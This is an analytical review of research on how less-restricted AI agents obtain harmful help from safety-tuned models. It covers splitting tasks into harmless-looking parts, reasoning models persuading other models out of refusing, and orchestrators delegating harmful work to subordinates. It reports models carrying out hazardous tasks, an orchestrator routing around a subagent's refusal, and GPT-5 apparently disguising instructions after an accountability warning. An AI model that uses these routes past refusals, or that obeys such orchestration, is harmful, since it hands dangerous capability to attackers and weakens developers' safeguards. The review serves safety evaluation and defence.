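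They also checked whether the parts looked harmless by showing each one, without its context, to three *guard models*, which are classifiers trained to flag harmful text. The guards passed 97% of them. Human reviewers checked 150 of the parts and agreed with each guard's labels 95% to 99% of the time. If a task had six parts, each with an independent 3% chance of being flagged, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged part. A guard would therefore interrupt some of these attacks, but far too few to be a reliable defense.

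As a control, Kothamasu and colleagues ran an agent on Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 whole tasks but completed none and passed only 6% of the individual checks. All seven safety-tuned agents passed a larger share of the checks on the same tasks, even though six of them refused most of the work, so willingness alone was not enough to complete the tasks.

This control doesn't show how much the safety-tuned agents added, because the altered Llama never tried the divided tasks. Each divided task comes with a plan, which makes the work easier as well as more innocent-looking. The effect on difficulty is visible in the results for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused relatively little in either form. It completed 21% of the whole tasks it didn't refuse and 33% of the divided ones. An altered Llama with the same plan might have completed some tasks too. It is also a small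 model from 2024, and a current attacker has better choices. GLM-5.3, one of the six agents that completed 43–68% of the divided tasks, is open-weight, so an attacker could download it and remove its refusals instead of dividing the task.

GPT-4o, an older safety-tuned model, produced the plans and divided every harmful task in the set into parts. DecompBench therefore shows that the planner's safety tuning was not much of an obstacle, but it gives no evidence that a less-restricted model could have planned as well. After the planning, a single safety-tuned agent performs every part, whereas in the pairs of Jones and colleagues a weaker model carries out the forbidden steps. DecompBench's design is close to the 2023 argument about permitted strings.

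### A weak model that decides what to ask next

In *Divide, Consult, Conquer*, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested a setup much closer to the strategy that Jones and colleagues had left for later work. They gave the goal to a less-restricted open-weight model, which worked on the task itself and could query a stronger model whenever it got stuck. The open-weight model tried out each answer and then decided what to do next. The stronger model received each question in a new session, with no other information about the task.

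The experiments used four open-weight models with refusals removed as orchestrators, which could consult GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The main tasks came from two public security benchmarks that are graded automatically. CyBench consists of hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a secret code, and BountyBench asks for working attacks on known flaws in real software.

Russinovich and colleagues counted only tasks that met three conditions: the strong model could solve the task when asked directly, it refused the same task under an added safety policy, and the weak model failed in up to three attempts with the same supporting software but no other model to consult. These conditions resemble those of Brown and colleagues, but apply to whole tasks instead of exam questions.

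| Orchestrator | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |

The strong models were the same in every row, so the large differences must come from the orchestrators. Google's Gemma 4 31B turned help from GPT-5.5 into a solution on more than half of its CyBench tasks, while the smaller Gemma did so on a tenth. Size doesn't fully explain the differences, since Meta's Muse Glimmer is nearly as large as the bigger Gemma but solved six puzzles with either consultant and no real-software tasks. Ability without help doesn't fully explain them either, since Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B each solved 14 of the 43 usable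 BountyBench tasks alone, but only Gemma gained anything from GPT-5.5. Knowing what to ask and what to do with the answer seems to be a separate and apparently scarcer skill.

The fractions are smaller when calculated over the full benchmarks. Eight extra CyBench tasks out of 43 is a gain of 19 percentage points for the best orchestrator, and three extra BountyBench tasks out of 43 is a gain of 7 points.

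Some of the recovered tasks may also reflect luck. If the weak model can solve a certain task one time in five, it has about a 51% chance of failing three attempts, which would put the task on the list, and then about a 49% chance of solving it in three more attempts without help. As Russinovich and colleagues describe the protocol, the unassisted model tried the tasks only before the selection, so the results don't separate luck from real help. The researchers call the figures primarily descriptive. Luck probably isn't the main explanation, because it should have helped the other orchestrators too, and Muse Glimmer recovered none of 35 tasks on BountyBench.

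A more basic limitation is that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 solved all of these tasks when asked directly with their makers' ordinary safeguards in place, so someone attacking the commercial models would not have needed to split these tasks. The models refused only because the experimenters added a stricter policy, which they also included in every consultation. This is a reasonable way to test whether splitting a task would get round such a policy, and with a good orchestrator it often would.

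In the biology experiment, GPT-5.5 consistently refused the direct requests. Gemma 4 31B alone averaged 62 points out of 100 on harmful requests, judged by criteria that a specialist had written. Adding the supporting software, with no consultant, raised the average by 13 points to 75. Consulting either GPT-5.5 or xAI's Grok 4.3 added about 8 more, bringing it to 83. Grok 4.3 was both the judge and one of the consultants. The assisted versions of Gemma could also see the grading criteria, while the unaided version could not, which may account for some of the software's contribution. It is unclear how much an 8-point gain would help someone in a laboratory.

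### Training on permitted answers

An attacker can also use the strong model's answers to improve the weak model in advance. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on permitted answers from a safeguarded one and tested it on eight tasks in hazardous chemistry. The training closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted version of the stronger one. Training on openly harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards did limit what the attacker could gain. But after the training, the attacker no longer needs the strong model, and its developer has no further requests to refuse or monitor. To grade the results, Kaunismaa and colleagues had another model compare each answer with reference answers. This method agreed with human experts on 88% of pairs and caught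 half of the serious mistakes that the researchers had planted. An older method, which counted technical keywords, agreed on 75% and caught only about a tenth of the mistakes. The specialist's criteria that Russinovich and colleagues used in their biology experiment may well be better than a keyword count, but without a similar test nobody can tell how many of those 83-point answers contain an error that would make them useless.

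## Experiments in which one model tries to talk another out of refusing

Splitting a task mostly avoids refusals, but an agent can also try to talk a model out of refusing. Human testers do this to find weaknesses before a model is released, and researchers have now had language models do it to see how often they succeed.

### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, gave four *reasoning models* written instructions for persuading another model to answer a harmful request, then let them work without human help. Reasoning models work through a problem before they reply, in text that the other side doesn't see. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests, 2,520 conversations in all. The requests ranged in seriousness from picking a lock to killing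 large numbers of people. Three models scored every answer from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

The headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a top-scoring answer at any point. If each pairing independently had only a one-in-ten chance on each request, the success rate would still be about 98%. The headline figure is therefore a poor guide to how a particular attacker would do against a particular target.

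The rates for individual models differ widely.

| Role | Model | Requests with a top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, against any of nine targets | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| | Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| | Qwen3 235B | 13% |
| Target, against any of four attackers | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| | Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| | GPT-4o | 61% |
| | o4-mini | 34% |
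| | Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

These figures also count a request as a success if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring answer. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means that it got such an answer from at least one target on 63 of the 70 requests. It can't be an average over the targets, because the rates in the table would limit any attacker's average to about 63% even if the two missing targets had given top-scoring answers every time.

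Persuasion still made a large difference for some targets. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers to about 4% of them, the most of any target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave in on only two requests across all four attackers. The test used few requests, so the 95% interval for its rate in the 2025 preprint is wide, from 0.8% to 9.8%, but even the upper end is far below the other targets' rates in the table.

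The attacking models were only partly autonomous, because a person had written much of their strategy into their instructions. They didn't appear able to succeed when told only briefly to get past the refusal, and with the full instructions they mostly used approaches those instructions supplied. This reliance may not matter much in practice, because somebody has to write such instructions only once and anyone can copy them.

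None of the four attacking models had its refusals removed. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped after getting a harmful answer, citing ethical or safety concerns. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and began trying to prevent the harm. A less-restricted version of DeepSeek-R1 might do somewhat better, while Qwen3's failures seem to come at least partly from a lack of skill.

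Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the attack requires advanced reasoning. Their evidence is a control in which DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, acted as the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Of the 900 answers it obtained, 4 got the top score. One control is thin evidence that reasoning is necessary. Reasoning also isn't sufficient, since Qwen3 235B does reason but obtained answers with a lower average score (0.55) than DeepSeek-V3 did (0.89).

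The scores measure how detailed and harmful an answer looks. They agreed closely with the researchers' own scores on a sample of 100 answers, but the researchers could check only some of the answers for accuracy. The study also didn't measure uplift.

In a small test of one defence, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed safety instruction to every message the targets received, and only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 led to a top-scoring answer. They didn't measure how many harmless requests the targets would then refuse, and the attacker had no chance to adapt its instructions to the defence.

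### How success depends on the gap in ability

The theoretical worry concerns a weak agent directing a strong target, and the four attackers Hagendorff and colleagues used are too few to show how the difference in ability matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs, with 22 attackers and 29 targets. All the attackers were open-weight models that the researchers had first trained further to remove their refusals, which makes them closer to the less-restricted agent in question than Hagendorff's attackers were.

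Each attacker tried 50 harmful requests with four established methods of automated persuasion. A request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and the analysis used the best method for each pair. For capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They converted the scores with the *logit* function, which stretches the scale near its ends:

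*logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))*

On this scale, moving from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large a step as moving from 50% to 55%. This seems reasonable for a test on which the last few questions are the hardest. The capability gap is the attacker's converted score minus the target's:

*gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)*

Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target, relating the gap to the logit of the success rate. The median line, which they use for forecasting, is:

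*logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79*

When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. Putting that score into the formula gives these predictions for targets of different strength:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
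| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% |

An attacker weaker than its target is therefore predicted to fail on most requests, and its chances fall quickly as the capability gap widens. If somebody released an open-weight model that scored 80%, its predicted success rate against the same 85% target would be about 20%, four times the older attacker's rate. Panfilov and colleagues so recommend that developers retest deployed systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

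In one fairly demanding test, a version of the curve fitted only to targets from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were more capable than any of the attackers. The curve's exact percentages at the low end are less reliable. For gaps below −3.5, the median line predicts success rates of about 0.1% or less, but the paper reports only that success didn't exceed 20%.

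The counting rule also favours the attacker, because a separate judging model examined all the attempts afterwards and counted the attack as a success if any of them had worked. An agent working alone would have to recognise the successful answer itself. When Panfilov and colleagues changed the model that judged attempts during the attack, the success rate stayed nearly constant if any of 25 attempts could count, but rose with the judge's ability if only the top-ranked attempt counted. A weak agent may therefore obtain a harmful answer but fail to select it.

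Attacker models' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro than with their scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuading a model takes the same kind of psychological insight as manipulating people. If so, an open-weight model with unremarkable scores on tests of hazardous science could still be a good attacker. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasiveness directly.

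### Training can move either side off the curve

MMLU-Pro has no questions about refusing harmful requests, so its scores predict resistance only to the extent that more capable models also get better safety training or apply their training better. Four early Llama models were much harder to persuade than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the Llama 2 models to refuse too readily, and that Llama 3 8B was trained against attacks like these. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Hagendorff and colleagues also found a mismatch between capability and resistance. Llama 3.1 70B is older and generally weaker than DeepSeek-V3 but gave in about a third as often.

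Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is more sceptical that capability matters. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Panfilov and colleagues found an R² of 0.83 after leaving out the four Llama models. The range of models may explain much of the difference. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, whereas frontier models are similar in capability and differ much more in how much work their developers put into safeguards. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to that work. Within six months, the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but the institute still broke every system it tested.

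A developer can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to persuade. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, found that an automated multi-turn attack succeeded 96–100% of the time against six of ten frontier models.

Attackers can also improve through training. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), training an open-weight model to attack another agent raised its success rate from almost zero to about two thirds. Such training could make a model much more persuasive without changing its MMLU-Pro score, and the curve would then underestimate it. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but add that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. An attacker would then have to repeat the training as targets change, which takes more effort than downloading a model and giving it instructions.

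There is less evidence about the newest targets. No known test covers many attacker and target pairs using models released in 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reports that the cost of getting past current models' safeguards ranges from $58 to more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of widely applicable attacks tenfold for some models. The results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they don't show what a weaker model could achieve by persuasion alone.

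### Persuasion compared with splitting

On the fitted curve, persuasion becomes less likely to succeed as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. Splitting seems to follow the opposite pattern, since it mostly worked better with a stronger target in Jones and colleagues' experiments on flawed code. This is probably because a more capable model writes better code in reply to an ordinary request.

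A model without refusals can answer many harmful requests by itself about as well as an equally capable target would, so persuading that target provides little uplift, even though it may work fairly often. The attacker gains more from a much stronger target, but the curve predicts that such a target will usually refuse. An attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro would get the 85% target to answer about one request in twenty, with up to 25 attempts at each.

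Splitting escapes this trade-off only if the orchestrator can plan, and most of the orchestrators that Russinovich and colleagues tested made little use of a strong consultant. The evidence for the contrast between splitting and persuasion also comes mostly from different tasks and model generations. The closest to a direct comparison is the biology test by Brown and colleagues, where splitting did far better than persuasion against GPT-5 but no better against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The contrast is plausible and fits most of the results, but it is not established as a general rule.

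Persuasion is also easier for a provider to notice, at least when the target model often refuses. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments, Claude 4 Sonnet refused 50% of the attackers' messages, so an average ten-turn conversation contained about five refusals. A provider could count the refusals for each account and investigate the accounts with the most. DeepSeek-V3 refused only 4%, so a provider would have far fewer refusals to count.

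A model that resists persuasion in conversation may not resist it when working as an agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* found that GPT-5.5 was much easier to persuade inside a harness than on its own. The gap in general ability can't explain this, because the target was the same model in both cases. An orchestrator that gives the safety-tuned model a subordinate role might get compliance that it could not get by arguing.

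## Experiments in which one agent gives another its instructions

Researchers have tested whether a model will do things for another agent that it refuses to do when asked directly. When the model complies, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the other agent's position or the information that agent left out.

### Six models as manager and worker

A 2026 experiment tested six models on the same 49 hazardous tasks: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and versions of Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. The tasks covered seven areas, including network attacks, toxins, manipulative product design and intrusive employee monitoring.

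Each model first worked alone. When the work was delegated, an orchestrator received the task and wrote an instruction for a subordinate, which normally ran on the same model. The researchers gave the subordinate eight simulated tools per task, four of which could advance the harm. The tools returned plausible responses but had no real effect, so the experiment measured willingness to act rather than whether an attack would have worked.

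GPT-4o judged whether the harmful task had been refused, partly executed or fully executed. These are the full-execution rates for three of the models:

| Model | Alone | Pair | Pair with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% | 2% |

With 49 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. DeepSeek went from 15 tasks alone to 38 in the pair, far too large a change to be luck. GPT-5 went from 11 to 18, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of runs were independent. Claude fell from 10 to 2. In the version with tools, Claude's orchestrator refused 16 tasks and its subordinate refused 32 of the remaining 33. Delegation therefore doesn't weaken refusals in general, though it greatly weakened DeepSeek's.

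The Qwen pair's results differed depending on whether the subordinate had tools. The pair fully executed 63% of tasks when the output was only text. When the subordinate had tools, it made a call that GPT-4o classified as malicious in 18% of tasks and called an irrelevant tool in 41%. The researchers interpret the irrelevant calls as evasion rather than real caution.

The paper attributes the rise in harm to two mechanisms. The orchestrator behaves as though passing on the work also passes on the responsibility, and the subordinate complies with what looks like an instruction from a superior. DeepSeek's behavior fits the first mechanism well. It refused 41% of the tasks when working alone but only 10% as an orchestrator, and it passed the harmful aim on to its subordinate in 65% of tasks.

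The evidence about subordinates is harder to interpret. GPT-5's orchestrator refused 14 tasks, passed on the harmful aim in one, and rewrote the other 34 into instructions that GPT-4o judged free of harmful intent. The subordinate still fully executed 18 tasks, at least 17 of them from the rewritten instructions. GPT-4o could see the original task while judging, and its rules required it to count any result that still served the harmful objective.

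Some of the tasks are also close to ordinary work. One asks for a script that scans a network for open ports, which administrators routinely use. If the orchestrator doesn't mention the planned attack, a subordinate that writes the script may be doing what it would do for any user who sent the same request, rather than deferring to the orchestrator. None of the three arrangements had an ordinary user send the rewritten instructions, which would have tested this.

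### Changing what the orchestrator and the subordinate are told

The orchestrator's instructions in this experiment put it under pressure to perform. The researchers tried removing that pressure, and separately tried two kinds of safety instruction. They tested all three changes on DeepSeek and GPT-5, in the pair without tools.

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.2, full execution | GPT-5, full execution |
|---|---|---|
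| None | 78% | 37% |
| No pressure on the orchestrator | 47% | 41% |
| Safety instructions for the subordinate | 67% | 39% |
| Warning that the orchestrator will be held responsible | 22% | 53% |

Much of the increase in executed tasks when DeepSeek worked under delegation depended on the pressure. Without the pressure, the pair still executed 23 tasks, compared with 15 for DeepSeek alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

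The accountability warning stated that the system would log the subordinate's actions and trace them back to the orchestrator. DeepSeek's orchestrator then passed on a harmful aim in 6% of tasks instead of 65%, and it refused exactly as often as it did when working alone. GPT-5's orchestrator refused fewer tasks after the warning, and it and its subordinate fully executed 26 tasks instead of 18. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 responded by making its instructions look less harmful, which made the harm harder for the subordinate to recognise. This increase is about as uncertain as GPT-5's original rise, so the explanation needs a larger test.

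The changes to the orchestrator's instructions offer almost no protection against this attack, because the attacker writes those instructions and would not include a warning about accountability. A less-restricted model might also ignore such a warning. The change to the subordinate's instructions is more relevant, but it had little effect. DeepSeek's subordinate refused two more tasks, and GPT-5's refused the same number as before. The added text was moderate and allowed for security testing, so a stricter version might work better, but a caller that writes all of the subordinate's instructions could leave it out.

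Using one model as both orchestrator and subordinate is another limitation. This setup resembles some commercial systems, such as OpenAI's multi-agent mode for developers, in which subagents share the model and tools of the original request. But a less-restricted orchestrator wouldn't refuse the tasks that a safety-tuned one refuses. GPT-5's subordinate fully executed 18 of the 35 tasks that reached it, or 51%. If it had executed the same share of the 14 tasks that its orchestrator refused, the overall rate would have risen from 37% to 51%. That estimate is probably too high, because the refused tasks are likely to be the most plainly harmful ones. For Claude, removing the orchestrator's refusals would presumably matter much less, since the subordinate refused nearly everything by itself.

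In the experiment's summary, GPT-5's full execution rate is 61.2% as a subordinate under a more permissive orchestrator, compared with 22.5% alone. The 61.2% figure would be the most relevant in the experiment, but it matches neither the 37% in the pair nor the 49% in the pair with tools, and the researchers' description of their three arrangements doesn't explain where it comes from. It shouldn't carry much weight until somebody publishes the test behind it.

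### Losing the context that makes a task look dangerous

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, studied 300 tasks where the user asks for something harmless and the danger is on the computer's screen, much as in *SEAM*. The tasks include handling an email that turns out to be phishing and running a project's setup script that contains malicious code. They ran each agent three times on each task and counted an attack as successful if any run produced the harm. GPT-4o judged most of the tasks using notes written for each one, and its judgments closely matched those of human experts.

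Ding and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of tasks when it worked alone. They then placed it in CoAct-1, a framework in which an orchestrator divides the job into subtasks and another model operates the screen. The figure rose to 92.7% with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and Claude as the operator.

Using GPT-5 had little effect on the rate, which was still about 91% when Claude was both orchestrator and operator. No less-restricted orchestrator took part, so these results concern how a safety-tuned model behaves in a subordinate role, not what a hostile caller could achieve.

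Claude could take up to 15 steps when working alone, while CoAct-1 allowed up to five subtasks of five steps each. Some of the rise may come from having more steps in which to reach the harmful one. The extra steps can't explain all of it, because Claude also nearly stopped refusing. Almost all the refusals in CoAct-1 came from the orchestrator before it had delegated anything.

To find out why, Ding and colleagues selected 43 tasks that Claude alone had consistently refused at the first step and that the GPT-5 and Claude pair had failed to refuse in all three runs. They gave these tasks to Claude alone in three forms:

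| What Claude received | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All of the orchestrator's subtasks, joined together | 79.1% |
| An instruction reconstructed from those subtasks | 86.1% |

The first figure isn't zero because Claude doesn't refuse consistently from one run to the next. For the last row, the researchers showed Claude the subtasks and the opening screen, asked it to work out what the user wanted, and used its answer as the instruction.

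Ding and colleagues conclude that dividing the task hides the user's intent. But the original instructions were harmless, so the orchestrator had no harmful purpose to hide. Dividing the task apparently removed the context that helped Claude see that the screen was dangerous. In one example, Claude recognised an email with a script attached as phishing and refused to continue when it was given the user's instruction. It downloaded and ran the script when it was given a list of steps for reaching the same result.

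This test also helps answer the question that the six-model experiment left open. Claude received the joined subtasks in a single conversation, with no orchestrator. The rewording was therefore enough to produce most of the effect without a superior's authority or piecemeal delivery. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because Ding and colleagues chose the 43 tasks for showing the effect, and those tasks make up only about a seventh of the benchmark.

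A further test varied how much of the job the orchestrator put into each subtask, using 80 tasks on which the GPT-5 and Claude pair had done harm at least once. The orchestrator refused 5 of the 80 when each subtask covered only two actions and 15 when one subtask had to cover the entire job, probably because it then had to write out the whole risky plan. Claude, as the operator, refused no more than two tasks in any version. Nearly all of the protection in this system therefore came from the orchestrator, which an attacker would replace.

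The defences that Ding and colleagues tried worked unevenly. On 50 tasks where Claude Opus 4.5 had behaved harmfully in every run, adding an instruction to check for harm cut its rate of harmful behaviour to 50%, but lowered Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, a system that watches an agent's screen and corrects its reasoning, cut the rate for a small open-weight agent from 100% to 24%. It also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so much of its safety came from refusing tasks in general. All of these agents worked without a separate orchestrator, and the results may not carry over to a subordinate agent that receives less context.

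### Orchestrators that carry on after a refusal

An attack can continue after a subordinate agent refuses if the orchestrator can proceed without that agent. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) recorded which agent objected to a harmful task and what the rest of the system did next. They built most of their systems on GPT-4o and used GPT-4.1 to classify the records.

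In one example, an orchestrator gave a subagent a harmful task with the full context, and the subagent refused. The orchestrator then passed the same information to another subagent, which completed the task. The orchestrator was built to complete tasks, not to be malicious, but it had no adequate rule for handling a subagent's refusal on safety grounds.

Arora and colleagues describe this kind of override as critical but infrequent. In Magentic-One, an agent framework from Microsoft, it happened in 4.69% of runs on a test of harmful code. In most runs no subagent objected, so it is more useful to compare the overrides with the runs in which one did. Subagents stopped another 8.96% of runs, which means the system carried on after about a third of the objections. LangGraph, a rival framework, carried on after about a tenth. On AgentHarm, a test of openly harmful requests, Magentic-One's subagents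 stopped about half of the runs and the system never overrode them.

A less-restricted orchestrator would presumably continue after a refusal more often, since it has no reason to treat the refusal as anything but an obstacle. Continuing doesn't guarantee that the work gets done, however. If every available copy of the strong model refuses the hard part, the orchestrator has to give that part to a weaker model or do it itself.

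The results for orchestration are more mixed than the paper's emphasis suggests. Across the four tests, Arora and colleagues made eleven comparisons between a single agent and a system with a central orchestrator. The orchestrated system completed the harmful tasks more often in three comparisons and less often in eight. Magentic-One, an orchestrated system, had a completion rate of 83.7% on harmful code, compared with 62.5% for the single agent, but only 29% on AgentHarm, compared with 57.3% for the single agent.

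Part of the reason is that an orchestrated system gives a safety-tuned model several chances to refuse. On AgentHarm, refusals at the planning stage alone stopped 79% of LangGraph runs. An attacker who supplies the orchestrator avoids those refusals and keeps all the benefits of an orchestrated system.

The closest these experiments come to a permissive planner is Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model that Arora and colleagues also used in every role. In Magentic-One, its planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but its subagents stopped 82% of them. On harmful code, 99% of the runs went ahead without any objection. A permissive planner is therefore not enough to get harmful work done when the subagents can recognize the request as harmful and refuse it. Unlike a hostile orchestrator, however, Qwen's planner wasn't trying to conceal anything.

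Arora and colleagues also argue that subagents given tiny instructions, such as to click one button, can't recognize the harm. In a test involving websites, Magentic-One, which gives instructions this small, carried out 66% of tasks without objection, compared with 30% for LangGraph, which gives subagents larger jobs. This gap is weak evidence for the argument, because LangGraph's planner stopped over half of the tasks before they reached the subagents, and subagents in both systems stopped about a third of the tasks they received. LangGraph's subagents may still have been better at recognizing harm, since its planner had probably removed the most obvious cases. The 43-task test by Ding and colleagues is better evidence of lost context, because it used the same model throughout and changed only the instruction.

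### Requests that arrive as operations

An orchestrator usually asks a subordinate to do something with tools rather than answer a question. This difference can lower a model's refusal rate even when no other agent is involved.

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* measures this with 1,040 pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair have the same harmful intent, but one states it directly and the other expresses it through the use of tools.

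| Model | Refusals, direct request | Refusals, tool request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 85.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 69.9% |

The models complied with more than half of the tool-framed requests for operational harms such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. This makes sense if the effect depends on how much a request reveals, since a fraudulent payment can look like any other payment while hate speech has to contain hateful words.

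*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a much smaller effect. It tested five proprietary models with and without tools, using either a short prompt or a structured one. Tools raised the rate of failed refusals by about 4 percentage points with both kinds of prompt, and the structure of the prompt changed it by at most half a point. The choice of models could explain some of the difference from the matched pairs, but another plausible cause is that the matched pairs changed the wording of the request, while this test isolated the effect of having tools. If so, having tools matters somewhat, but describing the harm as a series of routine operations matters much more.

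*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the view that these are separate steps. On AgentHarm, models refused less often when they had access to tools, and even less often when they were instructed to act with them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested 2,304 prompts across four high-stakes domains and likewise found that a model's refusals in text don't reliably carry over to its tool calls.

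These results make it risky to attribute every failure in a multi-agent system to delegation, because a model moved from a chat window into a subordinate role often gains tools, receives reworded requests and loses context all at once. In the six-model experiment, tools can't explain DeepSeek's rise from 31% to 78%, since the pair had none at that stage. In DecompBench, the agents had tools whether they received a task whole or in parts, so splitting the task must have lowered the refusal rate.

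### What the developers' rules ask for

The companies' published rules give an orchestrator considerable authority, mostly because it occupies a position normally held by a person or business. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the chain of command as "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". It ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. An outside orchestrator that calls an OpenAI model through the API writes both the developer and user messages, so in practice its instructions carry the authority of those roles. The rules don't allow it to override OpenAI's own restrictions, but it doesn't need to if its request looks permissible.

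According to Anthropic, Claude's *principals*, the parties whose instructions it should act on, are "Anthropic itself, the operators who build on our API, and the end users". Anthropic says Claude should keep the same values when another AI acts as its operator or user, so Claude can't excuse harmful work by saying that a superior agent ordered it.

In the six-model experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly behaved as this rule requires, refusing more often in a pair than alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in CoAct-1 is harder to classify as a breach. The reworded steps gave it less reason to recognise the danger, so it didn't knowingly do for an orchestrator what it would have refused to do for a person. A rule about whose orders to follow can't help a model recognise danger. The behaviour of DeepSeek's and GPT-5's subordinates is hard to classify for the same reason, at least where the orchestrator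 had removed the harmful aim from the instruction.

If a developer tells subordinates to ask what a task is for, a hostile orchestrator can lie. Inspecting the work itself may be more promising, because the orchestrator doesn't control everything the subordinate can see. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes opened a script attached to an email before running it, and recognised the malicious code inside. But when a script belonged to a professional-looking software project with clear documentation, Opus ran it without reading it. It also read abusive messages in full and then forwarded them as instructed, apparently treating delivering abuse as different from writing it. A subordinate that makes this distinction could notice the harm and still carry it out.

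## What the stronger model adds when open models are close behind

A better open-weight model makes a better orchestrator, but it also needs the safety-tuned model less.

To illustrate how these effects interact with invented numbers, suppose a safety-tuned model delivers the hard part of a task 90% of the time if the orchestrator has planned correctly. An orchestrator that plans correctly 20% of the time and succeeds alone 5% of the time raises its success rate by 13 percentage points by using the safety-tuned model. If it plans correctly 70% of the time and succeeds alone 30% of the time, the gain is 33 points. If those rates are 95% and 80%, the gain is less than 6 points. The gain is largest for the mid-level orchestrator in this example because planning improves earlier than the hard skill. If planning improved later, pairing the models might never help much.

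The fair baseline for uplift is the best open-weight model available at the time, with its refusals removed and with the same tools and number of attempts as the stronger model. The biology test by Brown and colleagues and DecompBench both used small, much weaker models as baselines, so their results overstate what a well-equipped attacker would gain.

A rough ceiling on uplift doesn't require testing any pairs:

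*uplift ≤ success of the strong model without refusals − success of the best open-weight model*

A pair could exceed this ceiling if each model were better at a different part of the task. Otherwise the orchestrator can at best recover what the strong model could have done directly, and refusals and missing context make that harder.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score. On that score, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. The difference was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

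The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate would lengthen the lag to six months.

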